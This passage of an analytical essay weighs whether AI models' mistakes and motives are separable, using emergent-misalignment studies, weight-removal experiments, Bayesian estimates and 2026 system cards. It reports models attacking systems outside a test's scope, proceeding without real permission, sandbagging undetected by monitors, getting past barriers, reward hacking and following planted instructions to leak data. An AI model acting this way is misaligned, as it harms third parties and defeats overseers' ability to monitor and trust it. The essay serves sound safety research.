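The misaligned conduct is easy to reverse. The OpenAI team trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, which is odd if the insecure code had given the model a deep new goal. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that such reversals can mislead. In its experiments, misalignment also vanished after a few good examples, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length between the two training datasets. With the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned, and there was only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the change.

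Measuring misalignment is also a problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate can make a loss of ability look like a change in behavior, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, in which harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. On that view, the model has lost track of which character it is playing, more than it has adopted a villain's goals.

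Asking AI models about themselves doesn't settle whether their mistakes and motives are separate. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

### The argument from shared weights

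The structure of training gives reason to worry that the same process shapes both how an AI system interprets its input and what it pursues. Image classifiers and chatbots learn end to end, meaning that a single error signal adjusts all the weights at once. Training doesn't assign some weights to perception and others to goals, or keep the two sets separate.

A network with two weights shows how this happens. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get a percept, and multiplies the percept by w₂ to get an action:

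action = w₂ × w₁ × x

With x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the action is 6. If the developers wanted 5, the squared error is 1. The error rises at a rate of 6 per unit of w₁ and 4 per unit of w₂, so a training step of size 0.01 lowers w₁ to 1.94 and w₂ to 2.96, and the action drops to about 5.74. Training changes both stages based only on the error in the action. That error is not enough to determine whether the network misread the input or weighed it wrongly, because weights of 3 and 2 would have produced the same action as 2 and 3.

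Some evidence suggests that real networks share parts in this way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal states before and after narrow training. The changes on prompts from the training subject overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated questions, so the narrow training changed something the models use widely.

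The toy network shows that training can mix the two stages, but it doesn't show that training always does. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested how mixed they are by removing weights, much as neurologists learn from patients who have lost one ability to an injury and kept another. They gave each weight W a score:

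score = W × (rate at which the loss on a harmful answer changes with W)

If a weight is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, the score is their product, −0.1. Setting that weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that ordinary tasks depend on.

Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. The models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain what was wrong. Removing the weights for refusal left the ability to produce harmful answers intact. The sets of weights used to produce, refuse, explain and detect harmful content hardly overlapped. Emergent misalignment depended on yet other weights. When the researchers removed those before the narrow training, the models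 still learned the narrow behaviour, but it spread much less.

So end-to-end training can produce separable parts, which counts against treating a shared error signal as proof of shared machinery. Not everything is separable, since the same method could not remove factual knowledge without wider damage. The separation also appeared mainly in models that had been through alignment training, and it grew during that training.

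However, the abilities in this experiment don't quite match percepts and goals. Detecting harm is close to perception, but writing a harmful answer is a skill, which a person can have without any wish to use it. Orgad and colleagues also claim only that the weights they removed are necessary. A model that keeps only those weights stops working. A little training on harmful examples also brought most of the ability back.

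A more serious difficulty for the analogy with people comes from inputs. In the two-stage scheme, an input affects the percept and leaves the goal U alone. A language model receives its instructions and its information as one stream of text, so what works as its goal in a conversation can depend on the input as well:

a = the action that U(x) ranks highest, given p

Here a prompt x may change both p and U(x). A prompt that casts the model as a villain need not give it any false beliefs about the world. The weights stay the same and the next conversation starts afresh, so the model's lasting dispositions survive in the sense that a person's do. But the attacker may have changed what the model is trying to do during that conversation.

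### Whether the brain is different enough

The human brain doesn't fully separate perception from goals either. Even Pylyshyn's account isolates only early vision from the rest of cognition, and the argument from uniform cortex holds that the areas for seeing and planning are built alike. If incomplete separation meant that errors and goals must fail together, people fooled by adversarial images would be expected to want different things, and they don't seem to. Shared structure alone is therefore not enough to defeat the analogy between humans and AI systems.

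The difference between how humans and language models learn is a better reason to doubt that mistakes and motives are separate in AI systems. Human drives such as hunger or attachment to one's children come largely from evolution, and correcting a person's mistake about a cat doesn't change them. A language model gets its knowledge of cats and whatever it has in place of drives from the same kind of training on text. Training it on a few thousand examples of bad car advice can make it behave badly on unrelated topics such as money and politics, while few people would expect a bad car manual to have that effect on an apprentice mechanic.

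The apprentice comparison slightly overstates the difference between people and models, because the content of the lesson matters. The models in the teaching control learned the same insecure code without becoming malicious in general, and a person who spends years deceiving customers may well grow more dishonest at home. People also draw conclusions about themselves from what they do. The difference may be one of degree, and of how much a few thousand examples matter relative to everything learned before.

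The analogy with people works best for KataGo, whose training kept its goal fixed and whose errors are about the board. It also works for a chatbot convinced by a clever story that a harmful request is harmless. It works poorly for a chatbot that recognizes the harm and helps anyway, and it hardly applies to a model whose behavior changed after narrow training, because no misleading input is involved.

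### What looking inside can establish

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, can show that a network contains certain information, such as that a request is harmful, even when its answers give no sign of it. Researchers can also add or remove directions, features or weights to show that something inside the network affects its behavior.

The classifier in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* learned to detect harmful requests from the model's hidden states, but a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so its success doesn't show that the model believes a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues do speak of such a "belief". Their steering experiments support this better than a classifier could, because changing the signal changed the answers. However, steering can also push a network into states that no ordinary text would produce.

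People choose names such as "toxic persona" by reading the passages that activate a feature. Interfering with a supposed persona can also backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing a persona direction during a light form of training cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Steering the model away from the same kind of direction during a fuller form of training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because the training overcompensated. If the direction were simply the model's bad motive, steering away from it should not have increased misalignment.

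The OpenAI team says its own case was easy because it already knew which misbehaviour to look for, an automatic grader could spot it, and only a short stretch of training separated the two snapshots it compared. If a system acquired a misaligned goal gradually over its whole training and rarely showed it, there would be no clean earlier snapshot for comparison. Most of the other studies used open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, which are far less capable than the most advanced systems.

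No study has yet located a component in a language model that holds a lasting goal the way KataGo's estimate holds its forecast of the result, but researchers could already run a sharper version of the correction test. They could take requests that a model accepted after persuasive rewording, tell it the true purpose, and record both the harm signal and the answer. If the signal rises and the model refuses, the persuasion had changed how it interpreted the request, but if the signal rises and it still helps, the fault lies in a later step.

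## How much a robustness record says about an AI's motives

Researchers can run a correction test on only one answer at a time. Outsiders often can't run it on closed models, so they mostly rely on the robustness record, which is the history of which attacks worked and how long each defence lasted. Human susceptibility to adversarial images affects the arguments from alien concepts, patching and exploitability in different ways, so they need separate treatment.

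### Evidence found almost everywhere

The argument from alien concepts goes from being fooled to having the wrong goals. Bayes' rule gives the size of that step:

P(misaligned | fooled) = P(fooled | misaligned) × P(misaligned) / P(fooled)

As an invented example, suppose you think a system has a 0.2 chance of having misaligned goals before you look at its robustness record. Suppose also that attackers repeatedly fool a misaligned system with probability 0.95 and a well-motivated one with probability 0.90. Out of 1,000 such systems, attackers would repeatedly fool 190 of the 200 misaligned ones and 720 of the 800 well-motivated ones. So 190 of the 910 fooled systems would be misaligned, and a record of failures raises the estimate only from 0.20 to about 0.21.

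If attackers could instead fool only 5% of well-motivated systems, they would fool 40 of the 800, and 190 of the 230 fooled systems, or about 83%, would be misaligned. Being fooled would then be strong evidence of misalignment. But a failure that turns up in almost every system, humans included, doesn't help identify the misaligned ones, just as a symptom that nearly everybody has doesn't help a doctor tell who is sick.

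The human case helps show that the true figure can't be as low as 0.05, because kind people often misjudge illusions. It is weaker support for a figure as high as 0.90, because perturbations sway people far less than they sway networks, so most people would not count as "repeatedly fooled" the way an image classifier is. KataGo is better evidence, since attackers beat it repeatedly although its goal was sound. But nobody has a collection of language models with known good goals on which to measure the figure directly.

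A hundred successful attacks provide little more evidence about a system's goals than the first few, because many attacks exploit the same weakness. By then everyone expects the next jailbreak, whatever the system's goals. If each success counted separately, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, ten would raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, and a hundred would raise it to 0.98. That calculation is valid only if, once you know the system's goals, one success tells you nothing about whether the next attack will work.

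How a system fails can tell us much more about its motives than how often it fails. Suppose researchers tell each fooled system the truth, and 60% of the misaligned systems continue doing harm, compared with 20% of the well-motivated ones, which perhaps distrust the correction. (These numbers are invented too.) If a system continues, the estimated probability that it is misaligned rises from 0.2 to 0.43.

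OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes something close to this test. The AI Security Institute placed Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model at the time, in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. On a generous reading, Astra resembles Christiano's assistant, who stops buying apples on learning that the boss prefers oranges.

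Astra's written reasoning before it acted makes the generous reading harder to accept. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered what was in scope, and often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes proceeded after only automated replies. It also often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's choices.

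### Ten broken patches

The human case doesn't refute the patching argument, because that argument is about the limits of training and testing. People can hold successfully taught values despite having a flaw that nobody can train away, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion. But upbringing works on drives that evolution already supplied, so its success is little evidence about whether developers can install goals by finding bad behaviour and training against it.

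Suppose a developer has released ten patches for some weakness and attackers have broken all ten. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next one fails as

(failures + 1) / (patches + 2) = 11/12, or about 0.92

The rule assumes that each patch fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. Ten failures in a row have probability p¹⁰, so high values of p become more credible. Averaging p with those weights gives

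∫p¹¹dp / ∫p¹⁰dp = (1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12

The estimated chance that the eleventh patch fails is below 1 because ten failures in a row can easily happen when the true failure rate is only 0.9. The estimate is reliable only if the eleventh patch resembles the first ten, and it may not, because developers learn and sometimes change methods altogether.

The same rule can just as easily lead to optimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent and found no successful attack in 129 scenarios. These attacks hide instructions in material an AI reads, such as a web page. By the rule of succession, the chance of success in the next scenario is 1/131, or under 1%. That estimate would be fair if the next scenario were drawn from the same pool as the other 129, but real attackers choose their next attempt after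 seeing what the defence stops. OpenAI had said the previous December that this kind of attack might never be fully solved.

The figure of 11/12 is for patches against attackers, and you have to decide how far to apply it to goals. One way is to let w be the chance that training a goal is like patching a weakness, and b the chance of failure you would otherwise expect:

chance that goal training fails = w × 11/12 + (1 − w) × b

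If b is 0.2, which is also an invented number, the answer is about 0.27 when w is 0.1, 0.56 when w is 0.5, and 0.85 when w is 0.9. The answer depends mostly on w, which no experiment has measured.

Some considerations favour a high value:

- Developers find and remove bad conduct in much the way they patch jailbreaks, and Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains hard.
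- A broken image defence shows up quickly, but a misaligned goal may not show itself until a situation arises that nobody tested.
- Capable models notice tests, which image classifiers can't do. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that an environment one generation of models takes for real may look artificial to the next.

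Others favour a low one:

- A patch has to hold against somebody searching for the worst input. A goal mostly has to hold in the situations that come up, although an agent's own planning can do some of the searching.
- Training in good conduct seems to carry over to some new situations. OpenAI built two tests after it had finished training Astra. In one, a second AI blocks a command, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs while Astra never did. In the other, the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
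- Researchers may publish defences they have broken more readily than defences that held, so ten failures out of ten could overstate the true rate.

The carry-over to new situations is the most direct evidence on either list because it concerns behavior rather than pictures. The carry-over is only partial, though, because in 19% of runs, which is still a lot, a model ignored a barrier it had seen.

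### Harm without a bad motive

The human case supports the argument from exploitability, since tricksters often get well-meaning people to do harm. When the concern is exploitability, an AI's robustness record is direct evidence of danger.

Even a low attack success rate can add up over many attempts. On OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to plant instructions in outside content, up from 96.23%. If 0.21% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and about an 88% chance in 1,000. At a given success rate, these chances are the same whatever the model's motives.

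A system can act on false beliefs about its situation without being attacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

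The false briefing makes these cases look like that of the driver who mistook a pedestrian for a shadow. However, the AI Security Institute notes that before going out of scope in earlier incidents, models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated. A model that writes "this is only a simulation" may believe it or may be producing a convenient reason to carry on. The correction test would help distinguish these possibilities.

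### Why resisting attack proves little

An AI system that resists manipulation may still have misaligned goals. A misaligned system has a reason to resist planted instructions, because obeying them would serve an outsider's goals instead of its own. It may also refuse jailbreaks for as long as refusing keeps its developers satisfied.

In the invented example, attackers fail to fool 10 of the 200 misaligned systems and 80 of the 800 with good goals. A system that resists them is therefore misaligned with probability 10/90, or about 0.11. Resistance lowers the estimate from 0.20 by much more than being fooled raised it, because resistance is rarer. But the estimate falls only because the example assumes that misaligned systems are slightly easier to fool. If 10% of misaligned systems and 5% of the others resisted, resistance would raise the estimate to 0.33. Researchers could check which assumption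 is closer to the truth by deliberately training some models to have hidden bad goals and testing whether attackers fool them more or less easily than otherwise similar models.

A good robustness score can't settle what a model's motives are. Astra, for example, is harder to fool than Sol but also harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to sandbag, meaning to do badly on a test deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging by the model. It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra already sandbags on safety tasks it dislikes.

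Williams was voicing a suspicion, not reporting a result. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence about what Astra could hide. The robustness scores can't show whether it is hiding anything.

### Robustness and misconduct scores across models

If models that are easy to fool tended to have bad motives, models that are harder to fool should misbehave less. Misconduct tests don't measure motives directly, but they come closer than jailbreak tests do. Developers published scores on both kinds of test for several 2026 models.

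| Newer model against older | Resistance to planted instructions | Conduct in misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | Better (8.5% against 27.0%) | Better (0.063% of tasks flagged as severe, against 0.135%) |
| Claude Opus 5 against Opus 4.8 | Better (2.0% against 5.5%) | Better |
| Claude Opus 5.5 against Opus 5 | Similar or better on every test reported | Better |
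| Claude Mythos 5 against Mythos Preview | Better on one outside benchmark | Slightly worse |

The percentages for planted instructions are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, measured on benchmarks by the security company Gray Swan. To measure misconduct, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, let each model continue from the same point, and had an automated monitor grade the result. Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73. Anthropic's judgements are based on its automated behavioural audit, a set of simulated scenarios. It called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) later reported the best scores so far for Opus 5.5.

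Robustness and conduct scores improved together in three of the four comparisons, but this is weak evidence that one affects the other. The comparisons are between successive models from two developers, and each developer was working on both at the same time. In the remaining comparison, Anthropic reported the best outside score yet for Mythos 5 on planted instructions, but Mythos 5's conduct was slightly worse than Mythos Preview's.

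Alignment and robustness tests also overlap. In one of OpenAI's alignment tests, an agent finds a message board with notes urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the notes in 52% of runs and Astra never did. A planted note that tells an agent to leak data is also an injection attack, so the alignment and robustness scores are linked partly because of how OpenAI classifies its tests. OpenAI's training in good conduct also teaches models to spot such attacks.

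Robustness also varies from one test to another. When tested without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), despite its record score on the behavioural audit. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so its low refusal rate may partly reflect a looser line between legitimate and malicious requests. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 refused more harmful computer-use requests than Opus 5.5, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it was less resistant to planted instructions on Gray Swan's benchmark.

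A comparison across many developers would be more useful, and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker comes closest. It scores models on 17 measures, including reward hacking, where a model exploits gaps in the scoring without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Success rates for planted instructions ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

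Press accounts of the tracker mostly name different models at the extremes of each measure, so a correlation can't be calculated from them. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes Claude models as doing well on both measures and Nvidia models as among the worst on both. That would fit a link between robustness and motives, but it would also fit the explanation that some companies spend more than others on every kind of safety training.

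The data are too few to choose between these explanations. Even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 needs about 16 independent models to be statistically significant, and models from the same company are not independent. A developer could run a better test by giving a copy of one model extra robustness training and nothing else, then checking whether the copy also misbehaves less than the original in unrelated tasks.

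Misconduct scores can also mislead, because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. For this reason, and because its testing period was short, Apollo Research doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about alignment either way. But OpenAI later found that models that did better on a test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use, so such scores are still somewhat useful for comparing models.

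### How developers use the two kinds of evidence

Developers mostly treat robustness as evidence about misuse and conduct as evidence about motives. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's robustness and its alignment as separate findings, and calls alignment the main means of preventing misaligned behaviour. It treats robustness as a defence against people who want help with attacks, one layer alongside classifiers and monitoring. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The alignment tests OpenAI describes for GPT-6.2 cover behaviour such as bypassing restrictions, misleading users and exceeding permissions, but not resistance to jailbreaks.

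In 2025, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's, and likewise judged that a tendency to help the wrong people did not amount to a dangerous goal. It found none of the models egregiously misaligned, but it worried about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model except OpenAI's o3.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a chain of claims about misalignment, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the second claim, the report mainly cites experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, the particular training the models received, and an alignment assessment. The record of jailbreak defences holding or failing is not part of that main evidence.

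Anthropic's overall risk rating also rose while its models became much harder to hijack with planted instructions. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and said it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals. By September its rating for misalignment risk was "low", a step up. Anthropic attributed its greater uncertainty to the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had broken into real systems.
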